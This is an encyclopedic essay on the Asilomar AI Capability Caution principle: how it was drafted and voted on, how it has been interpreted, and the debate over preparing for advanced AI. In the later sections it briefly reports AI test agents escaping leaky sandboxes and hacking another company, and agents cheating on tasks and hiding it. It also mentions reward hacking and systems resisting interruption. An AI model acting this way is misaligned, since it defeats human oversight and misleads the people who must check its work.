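# The Asilomar Capability Caution Principle

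## The principle and how it was drafted

Capability Caution is the nineteenth of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of voluntary guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. It reads, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." An upper limit here is a level of ability that AI will never pass, whether in one task or in general.

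The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted the conference. FLI is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale risks. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Meia Chita-Tegmark; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, who also provided the institute's first funding.

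Two levels of ability come up constantly in discussion of the principle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all cognitive tasks. Principle 19 mentions neither. It stands first among five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues", after eighteen on research policy, ethics and values. The other four, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), are these:

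- Importance (20): advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it with matching care and resources.
- Risks (21): planning and mitigation should be in proportion to the expected impact of the risks that AI systems pose, "especially catastrophic or existential risks".
- Recursive Self-Improvement (22): systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number, must be under "strict safety and control measures".
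- Common Good (23): developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

In 2017, nobody knew whether AI would stall well below human ability. Principle 19 acknowledges this uncertainty and comes before the principle on machines that improve themselves. Principles 22 and 23 would have little use if everyone knew that AI would stall at that level.

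### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The Asilomar conference followed a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where the institute had gathered AI researchers. That meeting produced an open letter with a mild message. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) reports that the signatories thought rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Tegmark recalls in the epilogue of *Life 3.0* (2017) that the most alarming word in the letter was "pitfalls". Newspapers still ran headlines about a robot uprising.

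The organisers were cautious because they wanted signatures from the people who built the systems, and prominent researchers were still dismissing worry about advanced AI as premature. Two years later those people signed a list that refers to superintelligence and existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Tegmark thinks nobody could have got such principles adopted in Puerto Rico.

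One change in between was that more opinion on AI had been published. The White House, a Stanford study panel and the IEEE (a professional body for engineers) had issued reports. A new industry partnership had published its founding tenets, and Tegmark counts dozens of further reports and position papers. The institute said its purpose at Asilomar was to find out whether the field had any shared vision.

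### How the list took shape

Tegmark's epilogue and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) agree on the order of events. Lucas Perry, a member of the institute's team, read all the reports his colleagues had found and extracted the opinions in them. Aguirre started the next stage, a series of long conference calls in which the team grouped similar opinions and cut bureaucratic wording until they had a single list of short principles. They also added influential unpublished opinions that they knew from talks and conversation. Principle 19 could therefore have come from a published report, a talk or a conversation, and neither account specifies which.

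The condensed list still contained ambiguities and contradictions. In the month before the conference, the team sent it to the participants and asked for comments, better wordings and new principles. The replies led to what both accounts describe as a significantly revised list, which was the version participants had at Asilomar.

The drafting went through two more stages at the conference. First, small groups worked on the principles that interested them most. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) sets aside two hours for breakout sessions on each of the two full days, 6 and 7 January. The groups refined some principles, wrote new ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of each principle.

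Support was higher than the organisers had expected, above 97% for some principles. Tegmark writes that this allowed them to set a high threshold, which suggests that they chose it after seeing the results. They kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. They dropped some popular ones at the last minute and passed a sign-up sheet for the remaining 23 around the auditorium.

A 90% threshold favours loose statements, which people can accept for different reasons, over exact ones. Principle 19 is a loose statement. Dan Weld and Roman Yampolskiy both attended the meeting and endorsed the principle, but within days they had drawn very different conclusions from it. No one appears to have published an early draft of principle 19 or a separate vote count for it. The threshold implies only that at most about a tenth of the voters withheld their support.

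There is also no public record of the discussions in the breakout sessions. The organisers released talks and slides only where the speaker agreed, and Conn's programme links to videos of most of the main talks and panels but none of the breakout sessions. The programme does show that the possibility of human-level AI and superintelligence was still open to debate. One session on 7 January addressed the question of human-level AI, "Will it happen, and if so, when and how?", and the afternoon session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Three days earlier, at a workshop for the institute's grant holders, a panel of four researchers had discussed whether anyone would ever build human-level AI.

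### The twin that failed

Principle 19 shares its first nine words with "Consciousness caution", a rejected principle that Tegmark quotes in a note to his epilogue as one of his favourites among those that were not adopted. It read: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions as to whether or not ..." The drafters revised it many times, and in the last version they replaced the contentious word "consciousness" with "subjective experience". That version received 88% support, just short of adoption.

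The attendance list that Conn published has a little over 150 names. If everyone on it had voted, the gap between 88% and 90% would be three or four votes. The organisers have not said how many people voted, so this is only a rough estimate.

Tegmark does not report the objectors' reasons. Some may have held firm views about machine consciousness, and others may have thought the subject out of place on a list of guidelines. Both principles recommended the same modesty on the ground that experts disagree, but the one on consciousness fell just short of the required margin. Either way, the vote is slight evidence that the formula was not enough by itself to get a principle adopted.

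### Signatures and the California Legislature

The institute opened the list to outside signatures soon after the meeting, and it now has 5,720. A California resolution from 2023 divides these into 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names signatories including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

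Signatories endorsed all 23 principles as a set and could not accept or reject Capability Caution separately, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many of them cared about it. The milder 2015 letter has almost twice as many signatures, 11,251 by the Future of Life Institute's count.

California's legislature has taken up the list twice. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) 215 in April 2018. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, and it entered the state's records on 7 September. No member of either house voted against it. The resolution, which is not binding, expressed the Legislature's support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for building AI and for making public policy about it.

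The second attempt came in June 2023, when Assembly member Hoover introduced the nearly identical ACR 96. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later. It went no further, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), an online record of the measure, lists it as failed. The record shows no vote against it at any stage, so neglect seems a more likely cause than a change of mind.

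Neither episode was a considered judgement on AI's limits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 2023 hearing, *ACR 96* (2023), reprints principle 19 with the rest but does not comment on it. The analyst presents the list mainly as guidance on safety, privacy and accountability. She writes that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" then in the news, although principle 21 names existential risks.

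### Who was in the room

The institute describes its own conferences as "invite-only", and critics have questioned their right to speak for a field, let alone for the public. Blue and Hogan make this complaint most fully in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), starting from the 1975 conference that made Asilomar famous. About 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met there to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from different organisms. Their recommendations became the basis of federal research guidelines in 1976. Admirers treat the conference as a model of responsible science, but Blue and Hogan side with critics who hold that it let the developers of a technology define its dangers while everyone else had no say.

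Blue and Hogan think the 2017 meeting repeated the fault and added to it. The biologists of 1975 worked largely on public money and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. The AI meeting drew on wealthy backers and technology companies with a stake in the outcome, and its participants focused on speculative future dangers while existing systems were already doing documented harm. Blue and Hogan see the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting the people of the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They also quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, warning in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation.

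Some of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at more than 1,000, several times the number on the institute's list. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were absent, but she attended, and Kate Crawford, another well-known critic of the industry, spoke on the panel about AI and law. Their larger point still holds, because Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, all prominent for work on the present harms of AI, are not on the list, and members of the public had no part in choosing the questions.

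An opposing complaint had come within weeks of the conference. Bill Hibbard, who writes on the safety of advanced AI, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar. David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and Ben Goertzel, who chairs a conference series on AGI, were not invited either. The three had argued in a 2016 article that the public should know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, points out that the final list has only two narrow principles on transparency, one about harm and one about courts. He believed that he and his co-authors would have pressed for a stronger one at the conference, and he refused to sign without it. He did not object to principle 19, but his case shows that the choice of guests could affect what reached the vote.

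In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, defended the institute's work as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the IEEE and the White House. He thought the field by then needed someone to consolidate the existing lists, and he credited the institute with doing so instead of starting afresh. Perry's reading of the reports supports his account. But experts and officials wrote most of those reports too, so merging them does little to bring in the public. Lin's defence also covers only what came from published documents, and the origin of principle 19 is unknown.

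The guest list matters here because the principle's premise is that people disagree. Hibbard already believed that AI's potential was unlimited. Bender and Gebru, as Blue and Hogan report, have objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what automated systems can do. Had they all attended, the principle might have won a smaller share of the vote, but its opening claim that people disagree would have been easier to defend.

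## What the wording rules out and what it leaves open

Principle 19 consists of a reason (people disagree) and a piece of advice (avoid strong assumptions). The researchers who commented on it in 2017 mostly accepted both but differed over how demanding the advice is, which depends on four short phrases in the principle.

### The sentence phrase by phrase

The words "no consensus" don't specify whose agreement is missing. They most likely refer to AI researchers, or at least those the Future of Life Institute had invited. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, described a wide split among experts. Some expected human-level or even superhuman AI within a couple of decades, and others thought nobody would ever build it. The principle passed the 90% threshold, so nearly everyone in the room agreed that experts were divided.

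Disagreement can be a reason to be less confident. Suppose two researchers have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, but one is sure that AI will stall below human level and the other is sure that it will not. At least one of them has made a mistake, and unless one has an independent reason to think the mistake is the other's, both should be less sure. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, and not all of them accept the conclusion. The argument fails when one side has a proof, or evidence that the other has not seen.

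If the lack of consensus is the reason for caution, the caution should end when researchers agree. Conn instead ties its end to "concrete evidence" of what AI can someday achieve. These conditions may be met at different times, because researchers can agree based on thin evidence or keep disagreeing despite good evidence.

"Strong assumptions" could mean assumptions that imply a great deal, as in mathematics, or assumptions held with great confidence, as in ordinary speech. The ordinary sense fits better here, since disagreement is a reason to be less confident. A researcher who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will stall below human level has therefore made no strong assumption. Neither has an economist who leaves superintelligence out of a ten-year forecast to keep the model simple, as long as she remembers that she did so. Problems arise when the researcher's 70% becomes 99.9%, or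 when a government adopts a plan that would fail if the economist's simplification were wrong, though the principle sets no exact threshold.

An "upper limit" is a level of ability that AI will never exceed, while a timeline claim is about when AI will reach some level. Anyone who believes in a limit must also believe that AI will not have passed it by 2050, by 2100 or by any other year. But someone can be certain that AGI will not arrive this century without believing in any limit. The difference matters less in practice as the predicted date gets later, since a forecast that AGI is ten thousand years away would affect plans about as much as a claim that it is impossible.

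The words "future AI" cover any method anyone may invent, so listing what present systems do badly only weakly supports a limit. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that a self-driving car "has no idea it's driving you anywhere". He thought this lack of understanding was dangerous in the short term because people overestimate such systems, but he expected the danger to go away as the machines became smarter.

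### Three readings

On the narrow reading, the principle bars only confident claims that a limit exists. Tegmark supports this reading in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, where he tests whether the principles have substance by stating claims that would contradict them. His example for principle 19 is "Superintelligence is impossible!" The exact negation would be something like "Strong assumptions about upper limits are fine", but people do say that superintelligence is impossible, and the principle rules out saying it with such confidence. The test therefore shows that principle 19 is more than a platitude.

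The rejected principle on consciousness also supports the narrow reading. Its drafters warned against strong assumptions "as to whether or not" advanced AI would be conscious, which covers both answers, but the Capability Caution Principle has no similar wording about limits.

Selman read the principle as barring both confident claims that AI's abilities have a limit and confident claims that AI will reach superhuman ability. He told Conn that assuming either one "seems incorrect". He had seen exciting progress in AI stop before, and he would not promise that the rapid progress of the previous two or three years would continue, "but we should not assume that it won't".

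The wording partly supports Selman, because the assumption that AI has no limit is also an assumption "regarding upper limits". The stated reason supports him more strongly, since if disagreement among experts should make sceptics less sure, it should make believers less sure too. The narrow reading is probably what the drafters meant, but the even-handed one follows better from the reason they gave.

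On the worst-case reading, people should plan as if AI capability had no upper limit. Conn presents this as the principle's own argument, writing that until there is evidence, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". She restates this as "for now, anything is possible", but that is a weaker claim, because it allows for the possibility that a limit exists.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reached the same reading by analogy. He told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that researchers in cryptography and complexity theory plan for the worst case by default, and that AI safety researchers should likewise "assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare accordingly". If that assumption turned out to be wrong, he said, "we will still be in great shape".

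The other researchers Conn asked are harder to place. Stefano Ermon of Stanford said that prediction is difficult and that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present. That supports the even-handed reading, since forecasters can err in either direction, but he concluded that it is "better to play it safe", which is closer to Yampolskiy's position. Dan Weld accepted the wording but disliked what he thought it implied. His objection is part of the debate over whether worry about AI is premature.

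Two IBM researchers were thinking of AI's benefits. Guruduth Banavar described intelligence as the ability to process information from all sources, predict the future and adapt to it. He saw no reason why machines could not do that, and he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". He seems to have worried that people who assume a ceiling will stop trying to pass it. Francesca Rossi did not "see any upper limit" to what people and machines could achieve together. Her claim could still be true even if AI on its own had a low ceiling.

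### Does the principle tell us to plan for the worst?

The principle does not require people to follow Yampolskiy's advice and plan for the worst case. The narrow reading rules out assigning a probability of 0 to AI one day reaching superintelligence, while the worst-case reading requires everybody to plan as if the probability were 1. A planner who puts it at 0.1, and prepares to that degree, follows the principle but rejects his advice. Similarly, a doctor who finds a lump should not assume it is harmless, but she can order a biopsy before starting chemotherapy.

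Principle 21 on the same list also counts against the worst-case reading. Under it, efforts to reduce a risk should be "commensurate with their expected impact", and an expected impact is a harm multiplied by its probability. If planners had to assume the worst about capability, they would ignore the probability that AI becomes capable enough to do the harm.

Yampolskiy could still be right that planning for the worst is wise, whatever the principle implies, but his analogy is weaker than it looks. Cryptographers do assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. But they also make a strong, unproven assumption about an upper limit, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker's computers. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break most of the encryption in daily use. The one-time pad is secure even against such an attacker, but it needs a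 random key that is as long as the message and never reused, so few people use it.

Caution in cryptography also requires few resources, since a longer key usually adds only a little computing time. Preparing for maximally capable AI could require far more. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for addressing more urgent harms first, especially as researchers face tighter resources. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework by a committee of experts, also warns that fear and "misplaced concerns" can lead a society to use AI too little, through clumsy regulation, low investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

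The wording also leaves open what preparation would be enough. In the same interview with Conn, Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could control a superintelligent system and expected people to "lose all control" once such systems appeared. If he is right, the only sure preparation is not to build them. The Future of Life Institute took that position in September 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Principle 19 had treated a lack of consensus only as a reason to keep an open mind.

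If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a ban on it alone would forbid nothing that anyone could build, and the mistake would do as little harm as Yampolskiy expects. But regulators would not know the upper limit on AI capabilities. To be safe, they would have to stop developers well short of superintelligence, and people would lose the benefits of systems that were never dangerous.

The best reply on Yampolskiy's behalf is that a society can recover from wasting money on safety research but may not get a second chance if it loses control of a superintelligence. Much of the research would be useful in any case. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, who thought other problems far more urgent, still wanted machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions, because doctors would need explanations long before anyone built AGI.

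This reply justifies a good deal of preparation, but not Yampolskiy's further remark, about principle 20, that "it is impossible to over-prepare". It also requires estimating how likely and how large the loss is, which the worst-case reading was supposed to make unnecessary. Selman made a rough estimate of this kind when he told Conn that even a small chance of a very great harm deserves serious work by part of the research community, but "not everybody".

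The philosopher Patrick Lin warned Conn that a catastrophe affecting everyone in the world could dominate an expected-utility calculation even at odds of 0.000001%. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the expected toll at those odds is about 80 deaths, which is less alarming than he suggests. If the calculation also includes ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, the expected toll rises to 100 million. A planner who always defers to the largest imaginable harm will therefore be guided mostly by how many future people she chooses to count.

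### Hard cases

The differences between the readings are easiest to see in claims that people make about AI.

| Claim | Narrow reading | Even-handed reading | Worst-case reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machines can never understand" | Violation, if understanding means an ability | Violation, if understanding means an ability | Planners should not rely on it |
| "AGI is a century away" | No violation | Doubtful, if the speaker is sure that AGI will come | Planners may accept the date but must still prepare |
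| "Language models alone will not reach AGI" | No violation | No violation | No reason to relax, since another method may succeed |
| "No computer can beat the laws of physics" | No violation | No violation | In conflict with "no upper limits", taken literally |
| "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030" | No violation | Violation, if the speaker is sure | Planners should assume that it will come, though not by any given year |

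Whether principle 19 applies to a claim about machine understanding depends on what the speaker means. If she means that no machine will ever explain a joke or follow an argument as well as a person, she is asserting a limit on ability, and the principle applies. It does not apply if she means that a machine could do all this and still have no inner grasp of it, because that claim is about something close to consciousness.

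The claim about language models concerns only one method, so a person can hold it firmly and still expect AGI from another. It comes closer to a claim about the limits of AI as the speaker defines "language model" more broadly. Someone who applies the term to any system containing a text-predicting network, whatever memory, tools or further training engineers add, has ruled out a large part of future AI as a route to AGI.

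The laws of physics set an upper limit on AI capabilities, and people are very confident of this. The principle calls for caution because there is no consensus, but that reason doesn't apply here, since scientists agree that machines must obey physical law. Physicists have tried to calculate how far above human ability the limit lies, but that is a separate question. The two supporters of the worst-case reading differ on physical limits, since Yampolskiy's "maximally capable" can mean as capable as physics allows, while Conn's "anything is possible" makes no exception for them.

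The two claims with dates show a gap in the worst-case reading. Yampolskiy asks planners to assume a very high level of capability but gives no date for it. A planner could follow his advice, accept that AGI is a century away and wait eighty years to start preparing. Ruling that out would also require assuming the worst about timing, which principle 19 does not cover.

### How the meaning slipped

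Within a month of the conference, people were describing principle 19 as something other than advice about assumptions. On 1 February 2017 Hibbard, who thought AI's potential was unlimited, interpreted principles 19 and 20 as expressing the same view. Principle 20 does state that advanced AI could bring profound change. But on the even-handed reading of principle 19, someone who followed it would be as wary of claims that AI's potential is unlimited as of claims that something is impossible for AI.

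A Chinese translation makes the opposite mistake. In a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's list on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science department, the Chinese version of principle 19 means roughly "We should avoid excessively high assumptions about the upper limit of future AI capabilities, but there is not yet consensus on this point." Replacing "strong" with "excessively high" (过高) means the principle rules out only expecting too much of AI and leaves people free to declare superintelligence impossible. The translation also turns the lack of consensus from the reason for the advice into a reservation about it.

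This looks like a translator's error, because the university's Chinese copy is also imprecise elsewhere. Under Principle 6 in English, AI systems should be safe, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", whereas in the Chinese, people should verify the systems' applicability and feasibility. The institute offers its own Chinese version, but the university's copy has no named translator, and it is unclear whether the two share this wording.

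The English title caused confusion because "capability caution" can mean either caution in making claims about capability or caution towards capable machines. Floridi and colleagues took it in the second sense. They compared 47 principles from six sets of AI principles and sorted them under four headings from medical ethics and a new one, "explicability". They put "Capability Caution" in the title of their section on non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, beside privacy and security. The section lists the Asilomar warnings about an arms race and self-improving AI, and then the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities".

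Floridi and colleagues' summary of the principle leaves out the words "strong assumptions", so a reader could easily think that the Asilomar attendees wanted to cap what AI can do. Rossi co-wrote the summary, although in 2017 she had welcomed the principle because she saw no upper limit to what people and AI could do together. Floridi and colleagues hold that their five headings capture the meaning of all 47 principles. Principle 19 fits none of the headings well, because it concerns what people should believe about AI and they concern how people should build and use it.

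Later writers have taken the phrase from this framework. For example, *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones*, which deals with drones in public healthcare, cites Floridi and colleagues and presents capability caution as a way to minimise risks to things like privacy, safety and jobs. This use of the phrase has nothing to do with whether AI has an upper limit.

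## The reply to "too early to worry"

People who think it is too early to worry about advanced AI have at least three reasons. Some think superintelligence is impossible, some think it is far off, and some think nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Principle 19 contradicts only the first. Answering the other two also requires premises about how much warning there will be, how long preparation takes and what is at stake.

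### The dismissals

Andrew Ng made the best-known of these arguments in February 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu, a Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on evil AI for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but evil AI was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

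He expected computers to be creative one day and did not claim that AI had an upper limit. But he thought it would take a long time, because translation programs had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He repeated the Mars comparison in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), two months after the Asilomar conference.

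Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) came closer to declaring a limit. In its *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel of seventeen experts found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and added that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". "On the horizon" is about timing, but "probably even possible" suggests a limit. "Probably" may keep the sentence within principle 19, which lets people believe that a limit is more likely than not.

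At least one panellist did not believe in a limit. Brooks, a roboticist, wrote in an essay on the future of robotics that AGI was of course possible in principle, but much further away than people thought.

The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years but not impossible. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes its main conclusions. The White House report said worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the best policy is almost the same whether or not the worries are justified. The government should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. This combines the "far off" argument with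 a mild form of "nothing useful can be done yet", since it implies that special preparation would add little.

The White House report also described a consensus among private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. But it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. The report had called it very unlikely by 2036, only four years earlier, so experts probably agreed less than the report implied.

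Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who founded AMI Labs, made a recent version of the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). He also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take over. This second claim concerns how AI will arrive rather than a limit on its capabilities.

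LeCun was speaking a few months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run such tests. He said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he conceded an exception for mathematics and software development, which Ng had no need to do in 2015.

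### Four premises

People who want to start preparing now can reply to all these dismissals with a single argument:

1. No one knows that a limit will keep AI below a dangerous level of ability.
2. Advanced AI may arrive with little warning.
3. Safeguards take a long time to develop.
4. The stakes are high.

They conclude that some preparation should start now.

Principle 19 supplies only premise 1. The premise mentions a dangerous level of ability because almost everyone accepts that there is some limit, but a limit far above human ability would not protect anybody. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell lists several arguments that he thinks barely need refuting. One is that fears of superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity can be infinite.

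Premise 1 is an answer to anyone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible. Russell supports it by asking what evidence could show that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". He complains that the AI100 panel gave no evidence, and he compares the panel to a group of leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He is a little unfair to the panel, because he treats its sentence as a flat denial that human-level AI is possible and ignores the word "probably".

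Ng, however, could accept premise 1 and still refuse to work on AI safety. He never said that AI would not become dangerous, so he could sign principle 19 and still think that worrying now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. To answer him, someone would have to show that dangerous AI might arrive sooner or more suddenly than he expected, and that useful work can begin before it does.

Russell argues for premise 2 from the history of nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, warned that anyone who hoped to get power from the transmutation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell (2014) used this story in *Of myths and moonshine* to argue against Brooks, who had suggested that advanced AI was centuries away. Russell pointed out that a new idea can refute an expert's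 denial within hours.

The story shows that an expert's confidence is weak evidence that a breakthrough is far away. But Szilard's idea gave him almost twelve years' notice before the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945, and he did not demonstrate a fission reaction until March 1939. Russell also picked one striking case. A fair test would include all the experts who called something remote and turned out to be right.

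Other people might have had much less notice than Szilard. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) considers how people could tell when a vast engineering effort like the Manhattan Project could produce AGI. It suggests that a "runway" to AGI may become visible once researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and know which problems remain. The scientific route to nuclear weapons was clear by 1942, three years before the first bomb.

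Barack Obama was more hopeful about warning. In a 2016 interview that MIRI quotes, he said that if general intelligence took three or five decades to develop, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". That requires people to recognise the signs. When the White House asked researchers which milestones would show that AGI was near, they gave three kinds of answer:

- A single system manages broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine housework that a person can do.
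- One method replaces the separate methods that AI uses for different problems.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one area to another.

These signs don't have to appear together. By 2026 the same kind of model could write software and prove theorems, so someone watching for a single general method might have thought AGI was close. But LeCun said in Seoul that robots would need an entirely new kind of AI system, so someone waiting for the housecleaning robot might not have thought so.

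For premise 3, Russell argues that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He also rejects Ng's comparison because no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe, eat or drink there.

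The asteroid answers "far off" better than it answers "nothing useful can be done yet". Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and roughly what they had to deflect, and planners know that settlers on Mars will need air. Ng's complaint was that he did not know what to work on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more direct answer in his 2016 submission to the White House, which listed four "shovel ready" research topics:

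- supervising systems when people can check only some of their work
- making sure that systems do not resist interruption
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to its goal
- teaching systems what people value

Reward hacking has since become a practical problem. During the 2026 tests at OpenAI, some agents cheated on tasks they could not complete honestly and tried to hide it. So researchers were able to identify at least one real problem ten years ahead. It is less clear whether the early research did much to solve it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had no way to align superintelligent AI with human values and was not close to finding one. His statement supports the claim that safeguards take a long time, but Ng could also cite it as a sign that the early work achieved little.

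*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord rejects waiting until AGI is close and then rushing the safety work, because of the history of the atomic bomb. He expects key ideas to leak and rival teams to stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main wartime weapons laboratory. The leading team would then have very little time for safety research before its rivals caught up.

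Premise 4 needs its own defence, because capable AI might be harmless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one version of the worry into six steps. The first is that powerful AI is feasible. The others are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that merely look safe, that some will seek power over humans, that they will succeed, and that the result will be a catastrophe. Principle 19 has no bearing on the last five. LeCun could accept that AI has no relevant limit and still have no concerns about human extinction, the view reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

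The 2016 White House report accepted a version of this modest conclusion. It recommended some long-term research and said that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much preparation is enough.

### How timing changes the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how premises 2 and 3 combine. Suppose safeguards take 15 years to develop, and advanced AI arrives in 10, 30 or 60 years with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

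| Advanced AI arrives in | Probability | Work starts now, ready in year 15 | Work starts in 20 years, ready in year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2 | Too late | Too late |
| 30 years | 0.4 | In time | Too late |
| 60 years | 0.4 | In time | In time |
| Total chance of being too late | | 20% | 60% |

Waiting 20 years triples the chance of being too late, even though AI is most likely at least 30 years away. The likelihood that AI is far off is therefore not enough to justify waiting.

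The table does not show that work has to start today. With only these three dates, work started at any time in the next 15 years would be ready by year 30, and the chance of being too late would stay at 20%. This is partly because the example is so simple. If the middle date were equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 40 years from now, each year of delay after the fifth, up to the 25th, would add two percentage points to the risk.

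Suppose that Obama was right and a clear sign always appears 15 years before advanced AI. If no sign has appeared yet, advanced AI cannot be only 10 years away. People can wait for the sign, start preparing then and finish on time, so starting now does not make anyone safer. But this works only if the warning is at least as long as the preparation. If preparation takes 15 years, a reliable sign five years ahead would leave everyone who waited for it ten years late.

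The warning also has to be dependable. If it fails to appear one time in four, its absence today makes arrival in 10 years less likely but still possible. People who start now then have about a 6% chance of being too late, compared with 29% for people who wait.

Ng's view that early work is unproductive can also undermine the case for starting now. Suppose researchers know so little about advanced AI that, for the next 20 years, a year of work achieves only a tenth of what it will achieve later. Starting now would produce the equivalent of two years' progress by year 20, and the safeguards would be ready in year 33. That is too late if AI arrives in year 30, so the risk is still 60%, the same as if work began in year 20. For the safeguards to be ready by year 30, early work would have to be at least a quarter as productive as later work. Nobody has measured how productive early work is, though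 this may be the most important number in the dispute with Ng.

### Distraction and tiny probabilities

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed principle 19 but worried about its effect on readers. He told Conn that "as a scientist" he was against strong or unjustified assumptions about anything, so of course he agreed with it. But he said it seemed to imply that AI would become superhuman very soon, which he considered a distraction from larger and nearer problems. He was more worried about job loss and the need for guaranteed healthcare, education and a basic income. He also feared a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans much more than he feared a system deciding to do so by itself.

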